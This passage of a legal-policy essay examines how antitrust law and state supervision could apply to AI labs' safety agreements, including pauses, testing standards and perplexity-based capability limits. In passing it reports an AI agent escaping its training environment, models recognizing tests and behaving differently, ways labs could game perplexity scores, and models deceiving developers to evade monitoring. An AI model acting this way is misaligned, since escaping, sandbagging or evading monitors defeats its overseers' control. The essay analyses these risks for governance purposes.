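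Federal policy already favours some of this sharing. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, notes that the agencies left that statement in place when they withdrew their collaboration guidelines in 2024. But the group considers the statement too narrow for AI, because it focuses on technical details such as threat signatures and IP addresses and does not easily cover jailbreaks and poisoned training data.

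In 2015 Congress went further and exempted companies that exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Lawyers disagree about how much this helps AI labs. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the existing wording could cover relevant research, while Just Security's article treats current AI risks as outside that wording. The exemption also depends on renewals, because the 2015 law has an expiry date, originally September 2025.

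State supervision would add little to an agreement to share safety warnings. A warning about a jailbreak is most useful in the first few hours, and having an agency review each warning before it went out would delay it too long. If a state still wanted some oversight, the agency could decide which kinds of information the labs may share, who at each lab may see it and what they must remove first. That would help the labs stay within the law, but it probably would not give them immunity for every message, since *Patrick* requires review of particular acts.

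The legal position changes if the labs agree on what to do about a threat. If they agreed to refuse any customer that one of them suspected of distillation, that customer could lose every leading supplier at once, perhaps by mistake. The labs might also agree to release new models only to trusted partners at first, to delay distillers. Just Security's article explains that this works only if every company with a comparable model does it, and that such coordination could look like a limit on output. An agency would have to review either agreement as a restraint in its own right, however helpful the information behind it was.

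### Common testing standards

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Neither promised to change or withhold anything because of the results. They tested only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason.

Under a common standard, the labs would agree on which dangers to test for, how to run each capability evaluation and how to report the score. This would restrain competition only slightly, as long as each lab decides for itself what to do about a bad score. It may even help competition, because customers could compare models on the same tests.

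The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already reduces the antitrust risk of joint research and testing. It requires courts to judge such work under the rule of reason, even when the plaintiff sues under a similar state law, and it gives the same treatment to organisations that develop standards. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss.

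The Act has two gaps that matter to the labs. Felstead points out that it protects people who make or carry out a contract, so researchers who just phone each other may not qualify. It also excludes agreements that restrict how the participants market or supply their products. The need for a contract is less of a problem for testing than for responding to urgent threats, because labs can plan a testing programme months ahead. This also gives them time to ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which explains how the department would respond to their plan.

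Labs that only adopt a common test probably do not need immunity. One member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel thought a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety effectively under existing law.

Rival companies that agree on a safety standard might need immunity once the standard determines who can sell. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep a plastic version out of a fire-safety code. They recruited new members to the association that wrote the code, and those members voted the plastic conduit down. The Supreme Court held that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine did not protect this campaign, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law.

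If labs agreed to release only models that pass a safety test, an agency would have to decide whether the test measures a danger that the statute covers and whether the pass mark is right. It should also check whether small developers can have their models tested promptly and at a reasonable price. If a committee of labs could rewrite the questions every year, it could make the test harder or easier to pass, so the agency should review any significant change.

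### A pause after a failed test

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). As Felstead summarizes it, their scheme has five steps:

1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models and does not publish related research.
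3. Other developers learn about the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The capability undergoes investigation, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

Most of the antitrust risk comes from the scheme's third step, because one company's bad result stops another company's work. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

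| Version | What the labs promise | Felstead's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure to pause | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to commission tests, report failures to one another and pause | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, under which a failure at any lab can make the others pause | Still much like a joint limit on output, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
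| Legal requirement | Nothing to one another, because the law requires the pause | None from obeying the law |

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a voluntary pause. OpenAI reported that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That disadvantage explains why a lab that pauses by itself would like its rivals to promise the same.

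A voluntary promise can also become an agreement later. If a safety-conscious project gets close to human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead observes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it. By then the two might have an agreement to limit output.

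With a mutual auditor, labs try to pause jointly without a joint contract. Each lab makes its promise to the auditor and formally promises the other labs nothing. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help a lab argue for the rule of reason, but I doubt the separate contracts would hide the labs' agreement for long.

Each lab would sign knowing that the plan would work only if its rivals signed too, and under *Interstate Circuit* that may be enough to establish a conspiracy.

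In his June 2026 article, Felstead writes that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause effective are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement. State supervision largely removes this dilemma. Labs that want immunity should put every term in writing, because the agency can approve only what it has seen.

Labs that agree to pause therefore need immunity more than labs that share warnings or tests, and the 1993 Act will not help them because it excludes limits on supply. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 might help. According to Just Security's article, it would protect coordinated delays aimed at listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice first and, if sued, prove they had acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. They would not have to wait for an official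 to approve the delay, though they should have to under a state programme.

The agency would have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, three questions that Anthropic raised in the essay Felstead examined. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would also require someone to decide which of a rival's models are "similar" to the one that failed. A broad reading of "similar" could shut down most of that rival's research.

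### An invented example: four labs and a virus test

In this invented example, four labs called Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm operate in a state whose statute allows agreements to limit the development or release of AI models if they reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. The statute openly replaces competition to that extent, and no agreement takes effect until a state agency approves it in writing.

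In March the labs file an agreement. An independent tester will measure how much each new model helps a person without specialist training plan the production of a dangerous virus. A model fails if it scores 60 or more out of 100. Its developer must then stop training and releasing it, and the other labs must stop work on "comparable" models. A committee of the four labs will decide which models are comparable and when everyone may restart.

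So far the labs have made a proposal, but the agency has decided nothing. The labs support the proposal with the full contract, the scores of their existing models and their evidence for choosing 60. They have no immunity yet. If Cedar shelves a model in April on the understanding that the others will do the same, the agency's later approval probably won't cover that delay. It also won't cover a side letter the labs left out of the file.

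The agency publishes a notice and holds a hearing, where biologists, subscribers and a smaller developer give evidence. Its own experts repeat a sample of the tests. In June it issues a written decision that approves the agreement with four changes:

- A model now fails at 50, because the experts found that models scoring in the fifties already gave useful help.
- The agency, instead of the labs' committee, will decide which models are comparable and when work on each may restart.
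- A pause ends after 90 days unless the agency reviews the evidence again and extends it.
- The labs may not include a clause in which they promised not to recruit one another's biosecurity staff.

The labs can accept these terms or withdraw. If they accept, the restraint is the agency's decision, supported by the hearing record and the experts' results. The labs would lose their immunity if the agency had only checked their arithmetic and signed, or if they kept following their original version of the agreement in private.

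In October, Birch's new model scores 54. Birch stops work on it immediately, which it may do without anyone's permission. But it argues that some of the test questions had leaked into its training data, and on a fresh set of questions the model scores 47. The labs could probably apply the pass mark to a clear result themselves, but this one requires judgement, so the tester sends both sets of results to the agency. An official there finds that the fresh questions were easier and decides that the model has failed. If the labs' committee had settled the dispute, private competitors would have decided whether the pause began, and the immunity would be in doubt.

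The agency must then decide which rivals have to stop. It asks Alder, Cedar and Elm for confidential details of the models they are training, and does not share any lab's answers with the others. On 9 October it orders Alder and Cedar to stop work on one named model each. It does not order Elm to stop, because Elm's model is much weaker and an early version scored only 12. The order gives a reason for each choice.

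Suppose Cedar's chief executive now calls Elm's and complains that it is unfair for Elm to carry on, and Elm agrees to wait. The agency has not approved that promise, so the new agreement has no immunity, even though it has the same safety purpose and is made during an approved pause.

Alder's model passes the test in November with a score of 31, and the agency lets Alder resume on 20 November. Birch adds safeguards, scores 38 on new questions and resumes on 11 December. Cedar submits nothing, and the order against it expires on 7 January because the agency does not extend it. The agency decides whether to allow each early restart, based on new results from the tester.

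Alder gets a three-week lead over Birch, and the labs may be tempted to prevent this by agreeing to restart on the same day. That would be an agreement about when to compete, and the June approval would not cover it. Cedar could choose by itself to keep waiting after the order expired, but it would also be taking a risk if it arranged this with Birch.

If a subscriber later sued, the labs should be able to produce an official decision for every model the agreement kept off the market and every week of delay. Even that might not be enough if the officials, like Connecticut's, lacked information they needed.

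### A ceiling on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on "evolving limits" to how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They also said labs should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each capability threshold (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

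The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but labs already disagree about whether that is a good measure. Constantin reports that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that did not.

One company may lawfully publish such a proposal, but its rivals should be careful how they answer, because the *Buist* complaint relies on public replies of that kind. Altman and Brockman said that "every frontier lab should be willing to make" the underlying commitment, which is never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control.

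An agreed ceiling on capabilities would limit the quality of what labs can build, which is much of what they compete on. Felstead groups agreements to limit capabilities with agreements to delay releases, and sees both as possible output restrictions. A ceiling is arguably riskier than a pause, which begins with evidence about a particular model and can end within weeks. A ceiling also applies to models that nobody has built yet, some of which might be harmless.

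The ceiling could both help and hurt customers. If the leading lab reached it and had to stop, the others could catch up and might compete harder on price. But subscribers would lose the better models that competition might have produced, and a court applying the per se rule would not weigh that loss against the gain. A plaintiff could also quote OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

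Labs that adopted a ceiling by agreement would therefore need immunity, but an agency could not grant it under the present proposal, which sets no definite limit for the agency to review. The agency would have to decide where the ceiling belongs, how to measure it and which safeguards justify raising it. Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a reasonable aim, but the agency would need to specify how much monitoring is enough and what evidence would prove it.

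The agency would also have to keep reviewing a ceiling after approving it. If the agency approved a ceiling in January and the labs raised it on their own in June, the new ceiling would be a private choice, like the tobacco companies' pricing in *Bedell*. The agency should review the ceiling even if nobody has asked to change it, because better safeguards might have made it unnecessary.

Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. If he is right, and the ceiling always rises before any lab reaches it, the ceiling would not restrain the labs or make anyone safer, and the labs would hardly need immunity.

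A state that wanted an effective limit on AI capabilities would do better to set one itself. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman also wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A legislature has a better claim to speak for society than four companies do. Under *Fisher*, labs that merely obeyed the state's limit would have no agreement between them to defend against an antitrust claim.

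### Prices, customers and hiring

Labs that have stopped competing on one thing may find it convenient to stop competing on others. Felstead gives plausible examples. Two labs might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, or not to undercut each other, so that both can afford safety research. They might also agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Courts ordinarily treat both fixing prices and dividing up customers as illegal per se.

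Approval of a safety agreement would not protect arrangements on prices or wages. A statute about catastrophic harm does not express a policy of replacing competition in those areas, so these arrangements would fail the clear articulation condition even if the state supervised them.

A promise not to recruit is easy to overlook because it can sound like a security measure. In the invented example, the promise would stop biosecurity experts from getting a better offer. The labs might have said they wanted to keep those experts from taking secrets to a rival, but each lab could protect its secrets with confidentiality terms in its own contracts.

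The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes a similar list that Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, made for federal guidance. He would deny protection to bare agreements on price, output, wages or customers, and to restraints unrelated to a collaboration's legitimate aims. He would also deny it to rules that shut out other companies without a technical or investment reason, and to exchanges of sensitive information that the work does not need. A state agency could use the same list to review a filing, except that the agency may approve a limit on output if the statute allows one.

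The agency should ask the labs to disclose every other agreement among them and to confirm in writing that the list is complete. A hidden deal on prices would be illegal by itself, and it would give a plaintiff good evidence that safety was never the labs' reason for the pause.

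## How much technical capacity does the agency need?

No court has set a standard of expertise for a supervising agency. In *Ticor*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to judge how well a state regulates, but it asked whether the state had "played a substantial role in determining the specifics of the economic policy". An agency will find it hard to play that role if its officials don't understand what a frontier lab has told them.

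### Expertise and independent judgment

Wisconsin's officials never asked about the title insurers' expenses, and Connecticut's official had no authority to question them. In both states, the insurers' own figures determined what customers paid. An official who lacks the knowledge to question a lab's figures would also leave them untested.

That last step is an inference. The Court faulted the states for what their officials had failed to do and did not discuss what the officials knew. A lab defending its immunity could reply that a federal judge who examines officials' qualifications is grading the regulator, which the Court said it would not do. That reply is strong if the officials asked sensible questions and got an answer wrong, but much weaker if they could not have asked the questions at all.

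Without attacking anyone's qualifications, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask the official under oath why a model fails a test at 50 points and not at 60. If the official can only repeat the labs' reason, the decision will look like the labs' own, as the rates in Kentucky did when one employee took the movers' word for their costs.

An agency with few experts can still refuse an agreement, since a refusal doesn't restrain trade and so needs no antitrust immunity. The shortage limits what the agency can safely approve. A state could reasonably start with a small office that accepts only agreements it can check, such as a short delay after a well-understood test.

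### What the work requires

The agency needs at least five kinds of capacity to review a safety agreement, and each lets it make a decision it would otherwise have to leave to the labs.

| Capacity | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Access to models, including unreleased ones, and to internal test results | Whether the danger is real, and which models pose it |
| Staff who can design and read capability evaluations | Whether the test measures the danger in the statute, and where the pass mark belongs |
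| Computing power | Whether the labs' scores hold up when someone else runs the test |
| Secure handling of secrets | Which rivals must stop, when none of them may see the others' data |
| Economists | What customers and smaller developers lose, and whether a narrower limit would do |

Access to a company's information does little good if the agency can't use it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, with unusually high access to the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether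 its findings depended on the redacted material.

Those terms wouldn't suit a state agency, though they may suit a voluntary study. FTC staff look for written reasons, and a judge who cannot see the evidence behind them may conclude that the agency had no evidence. The legislature should therefore let the agency demand evidence and keep the sensitive part in a sealed record that a court can read. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to interpret it. The agency would therefore still have to make a difficult judgment even if it had full access.

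The staff would have to interpret test results that are easy to misread. If a model fails to help with a dangerous task, it may be unable to help, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or it may have recognized the test and behaved differently. The agency would also need to know exactly which version it tested and how much the lab has changed it since, because developers were already updating models almost weekly in 2025, according to the policy researcher Dean Ball.

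Computing power lets the agency repeat a lab's tests and, where necessary, train a copy of a model further to find out what it can do. The agency could run its tests on the lab's computers, under the control of its own staff, instead of owning the machines. This would cost less and avoid moving the model's weights, the files someone could use to copy the model.

The agency would hold several rivals' plans and test scores, which it would need to keep secret for antitrust reasons as well as security. If officials let one lab see when another expected to finish a model, they would be passing on information that helps rivals coordinate. The agency should keep separate files for each lab and tell each lab only what that lab must do.

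Economists would be useful in a safety agency. A limit that stops the leading lab while the others catch up has very different effects from one that keeps every company in its current position, and a biologist is unlikely to notice the difference. Economists could also check the labs' claim that customers would leave any company that slowed down alone.

### A worked example: limiting perplexity

A ceiling on capability needs a unit of measurement. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which their chief scientist had already proposed in some detail. It is a good test of what an agency needs to know because, although the idea is simple, nearly everything about applying it is difficult.

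Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Suppose that in a text of four tokens it gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Multiply the four probabilities, which gives 1/64.
2. Take the fourth root, because there were four tokens. This gives about 0.354, the typical probability that the model gave the right answer.
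3. Divide 1 by that number. The perplexity is about 2.83.

The model's perplexity was therefore 2.83, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.04, and call it log-perplexity or loss. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. Because lower loss means better prediction, a limit on capability would set a minimum loss, and a lab that wanted to evade the limit would try to make its model's loss look higher than it was.

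In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's scores as a first step. The idea is that most of what a model can do comes from learning to predict, so one score may be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage at length. It concerns models with a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss for each token. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in that range but does not know what they will be. He proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the present method of monitoring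 a model's written reasoning.

An agency reviewing such a limit would have little time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. Pachocki's range is 0.02 wide. OpenAI would have taken about eleven months to cross it at the old rate, and would take less than seven weeks at the new one. An agency that needed three months for notice, a hearing and a decision would finish after the models had already crossed the range.

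The recent fall may be less regular than the line suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

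First, pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards it for solving problems or writing working code. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan's figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

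Kaplan's second objection is that a lab can worsen its model's score with almost no effort and without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, making the product in the calculation above zero. Its perplexity would then be infinite, so a rule against low perplexity would never catch it.

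An auditor would spot the missing letter at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions. Competent auditors would have to read the training algorithms and data to find them, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would still be hard to classify. A lab might start training its models to predict several tokens at a time, for good technical reasons, and get a worse score on the old measure as a side effect.

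The third objection is that an agency could increase the danger by approving a safety limit that applies only to pretraining. Labs would then put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

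Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly argues that progress in monitoring and the share of development work done by AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

Both chief scientists have a stake in how the limit is set. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. A simple comparison would therefore put Anthropic closer to any fixed limit. Kaplan's objections may still be right, and Pachocki had acknowledged that labs are hard to compare and that the measure neglects later training. But if the agency adopted either man's view without checking it, it would let one competitor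 choose the rule for another.

In the exchange, Pachocki wrote of limits that developers would be committed to, while Kaplan described measures that labs could adopt individually. The difference also matters for antitrust law, because a lab that really chooses its own limit doesn't need immunity or agency supervision.

### What the agency would have to establish

Suppose several labs ask the agency to approve an agreement not to train any model with a log-perplexity below 0.70. The statute allows limits that reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. The agency would need to answer several questions before approving this threshold.

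Differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can greatly change a model's perplexity score. Two equally good models might both give the word "laboratory" a probability of 1/16. If one splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into four tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its perplexity is 2. A rule against scores below 3 would stop only the second model. The agency could avoid this by averaging over letters instead of tokens.

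The agency would also need its own test text. OpenAI measured its models on data from its own codebase, which it presumably would not share with a rival, and a model that predicts OpenAI's code well may be no better at biology. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make one dataset for all the labs. The agency would have to replace the dataset from time to time and keep it secret, since a lab that trained on it would get a misleadingly low score.

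Connecting the measurement to harm is probably the hardest part. The legislature is concerned with catastrophes, not with a log-perplexity of 0.70 in itself, so the agency would need evidence that models below that number are more likely to cause the harm the statute covers. Pachocki offers little help, since he admits that he does not know what those models will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

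Even if lower perplexity is generally more dangerous, the agency needs a reason to choose 0.70 over 0.75. Under *Ticor*, it need not find the best number, but it should be able to explain its choice without simply citing the labs' proposal.

To prevent evasion, the agency would have to decide who inspects the training data and algorithms, what counts as gaming the score, and how much further training a lab may do on a model that has reached the limit. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training alone would be enough to turn today's pretrained models into AIs that outperform human AI researchers. If so, the agreement could restrict competition without doing much for safety.

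Officials could lift a limit when monitoring is "good enough" only if they had defined that standard in advance. They should also consider what will happen when they lift it. Larsen and colleagues warn of an overhang, meaning better training methods that labs discover during the limit but can't yet use. A lab could apply them all at once when the limit ends, and before then a thief could pass them to someone not bound by the agreement.

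Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support even a simple version of the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They note that Pachocki did not name one. A state agency could be the adjudicator, but it might do better to approve an agreement that uses the same number differently. A lab whose model reached a log-perplexity of 0.70 would have to submit it for capability evaluations, and the results would decide whether work has to stop. The agency would then need to show only that the score is a sensible reason to look more closely. That claim is much easier to defend, and Kaplan's point about forecasting supports it.

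### Money, people and tests that age

The federal government already has a body for evaluating AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but has struggled to pay for it. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, published in mid-2026, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed more than five times that, $84 million a year, to carry out its tasks under President Trump's AI action plan.

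A state could easily spend about as much as CAISI does. Twenty technical specialists at $400,000 each in annual salary and benefits would cost $8 million a year, more than half of CAISI's budget, before any spending on computing, security or economists. The $400,000 figure is an assumption and may be low given what frontier labs pay.

Hiring may be a tighter constraint than money. Axios quotes Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that fewer than 1 per cent of people with doctorates in AI go into government. A state would compete with the federal government and the labs for that small group. Its advantage over CAISI is that it could confine itself to the few agreements companies bring to it. It could also charge those companies a fee, since they want the immunity.

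The work is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

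If that rate continued for a year, 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Evaluators measure a task's length by having people do it, so each new generation of tests takes far more human labour to prepare than the last. If an agency budgets only for this year's tests, next year's models may pass all of them, and officials could not then use the results to decide which models to hold back.

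AI systems can't yet take over writing the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are strongest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but much of the agency's work, such as deciding whether a test resembles real danger, can't be checked that way.

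This difficulty doesn't rule out approval, but it affects how the legislature should write the statute. If the law allows a limit only when a model is shown to be dangerous, the agency may often be unable to decide. If it also allows a short-term limit when good tests cannot rule out the danger, officials need only show that the uncertainty is real. This policy is more cautious and would restrict competition more often. Since *Ticor* leaves the choice of policy to the state, the legislature should be free to adopt it.

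### How far can the agency rely on outsiders?

No state is likely to employ all the experts it needs, so the agency will have to use other people's tests. An outside laboratory can measure how well a model plans the production of a virus, and report the score with its margin of error. The agency can safely contract out that measurement. But if it also contracts out the decisions about whether the score is too high, whether rivals must stop too, and for how long, a private body will have set the terms of the restraint.

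FTC staff pointed to another reason for keeping the decision in government. In their 2015 guidance, they said they consider whether the state will accept political accountability for the scheme (Assam, 2015). Voters who dislike a delay can complain to the legislature about its agency, but they have no similar influence over a testing company.

*Ticor* left room for regulators to supervise by sampling but set no sample size. Probability can help an agency choose one. Suppose the labs file 100 test results, of which five are false. If the agency picks 20 at random and repeats those tests, it has about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one false result. It would have to repeat 45 to raise the chance to 95 per cent.

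Sampling is poor at finding a single false result. If only one of the 100 results were false, repeating 20 of the tests would give the agency a 20 per cent chance of catching it. A lab has most reason to falsify the result that decides whether it must stop its model, so the agency should repeat every decisive test itself, or have someone it trusts do so, and sample the rest.

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI labs, or soon will. In November Amodei listed five elements he wants in a federal law: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He added that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they are to come from several organizations and have access comparable to that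 of the company's internal risk teams.

A state agency could learn a great deal from embedded evaluators. But they work under an arrangement the lab made, and METR's experience with redactions shows how much that can matter. Before relying on their reports, the agency should have the right to see the unredacted versions and to question the evaluators without the lab present.

If a lab chooses and pays its own tester, the tester has a reason to keep the lab happy. This could bias the results in either direction, because a lab that wants a rival stopped would welcome an alarming result. No decision on active supervision forbids the agency to consider such a report, and regulators routinely consider evidence from the companies they regulate. The risk is that the agency would have no other evidence. It would be better for the labs to pay a fee to the state, and for the agency to choose the tester,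 set the questions and receive the results first.

**Private certifiers.** *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) would give private bodies a much larger role. Government would authorize and oversee several of them, and each would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would get protection from lawsuits over harm users caused by misusing their models. Ball prefers this to one central regulator because he doubts that ordinary government agencies could adapt fast enough.

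His warning about fixed thresholds applies well to the perplexity dispute. He observes that many earlier rules would have missed the first reasoning models, whose abilities came from training after pretraining. Competing certifiers might notice such a change sooner than a state office would.

Ball designed the scheme to limit developers' liability when users misuse their models, and it would not transfer easily to antitrust law. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but labs that could choose their certifier might still pick the one most likely to approve their agreement. More importantly, a state that authorized a certifier and left it to approve safety agreements would be doing something similar to what Oregon did with hospital peer review, where the state required a private procedure but had no say over its decisions. The agreements would probably lack immunity for the same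 reason.

Private certifiers could still be useful if the agency treated their certificates only as evidence. A certifier would test the models, examine the agreement and recommend a decision. The agency would read the report, question the certifier, and then decide whether to approve, change or reject the agreement. Ball also suggests that a private governance body could act as an intermediary when labs need to share safety information but antitrust law makes direct exchange risky. That role would suit a certifier better than deciding who may release a model.

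The agency needs at least a few technical experts of its own. They must be able to tell a strong report from a weak one and to order a second test when something looks wrong, but they don't have to be able to build a frontier model or run every test. Without them, the agency would have to accept whatever the outside evaluator concluded, and its approval would add nothing to the evaluator's decision.

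## Do existing state AI laws already provide active supervision?

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier AI, but none of these laws provides active supervision, even for a lab that reports to all three states. They regulate how each developer manages its own risks, and they don't give any official the job of approving agreements between rival developers.

### What the three states receive

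The laws use almost the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties apply to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

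The California Legislature acted first. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and acts on the results. The developer chooses its own thresholds. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It also receives summaries of the risks from models that the developer uses internally.

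The office must review the incident reports, and it may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. SB 53 sets out no other response to an alarming report. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report or to follow its own framework, but only for a penalty. The Act provides for injunctions to protect whistleblowers, but not to stop a model's release.

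New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed one version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text (New York State Senate, 2026) copies much of SB 53 but creates a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services.

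Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, becoming the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
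| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
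| Power to change or block a model because it is dangerous | None | None | None |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes the three laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. On its face, the Illinois law does not let the state decide which models are good or bad.

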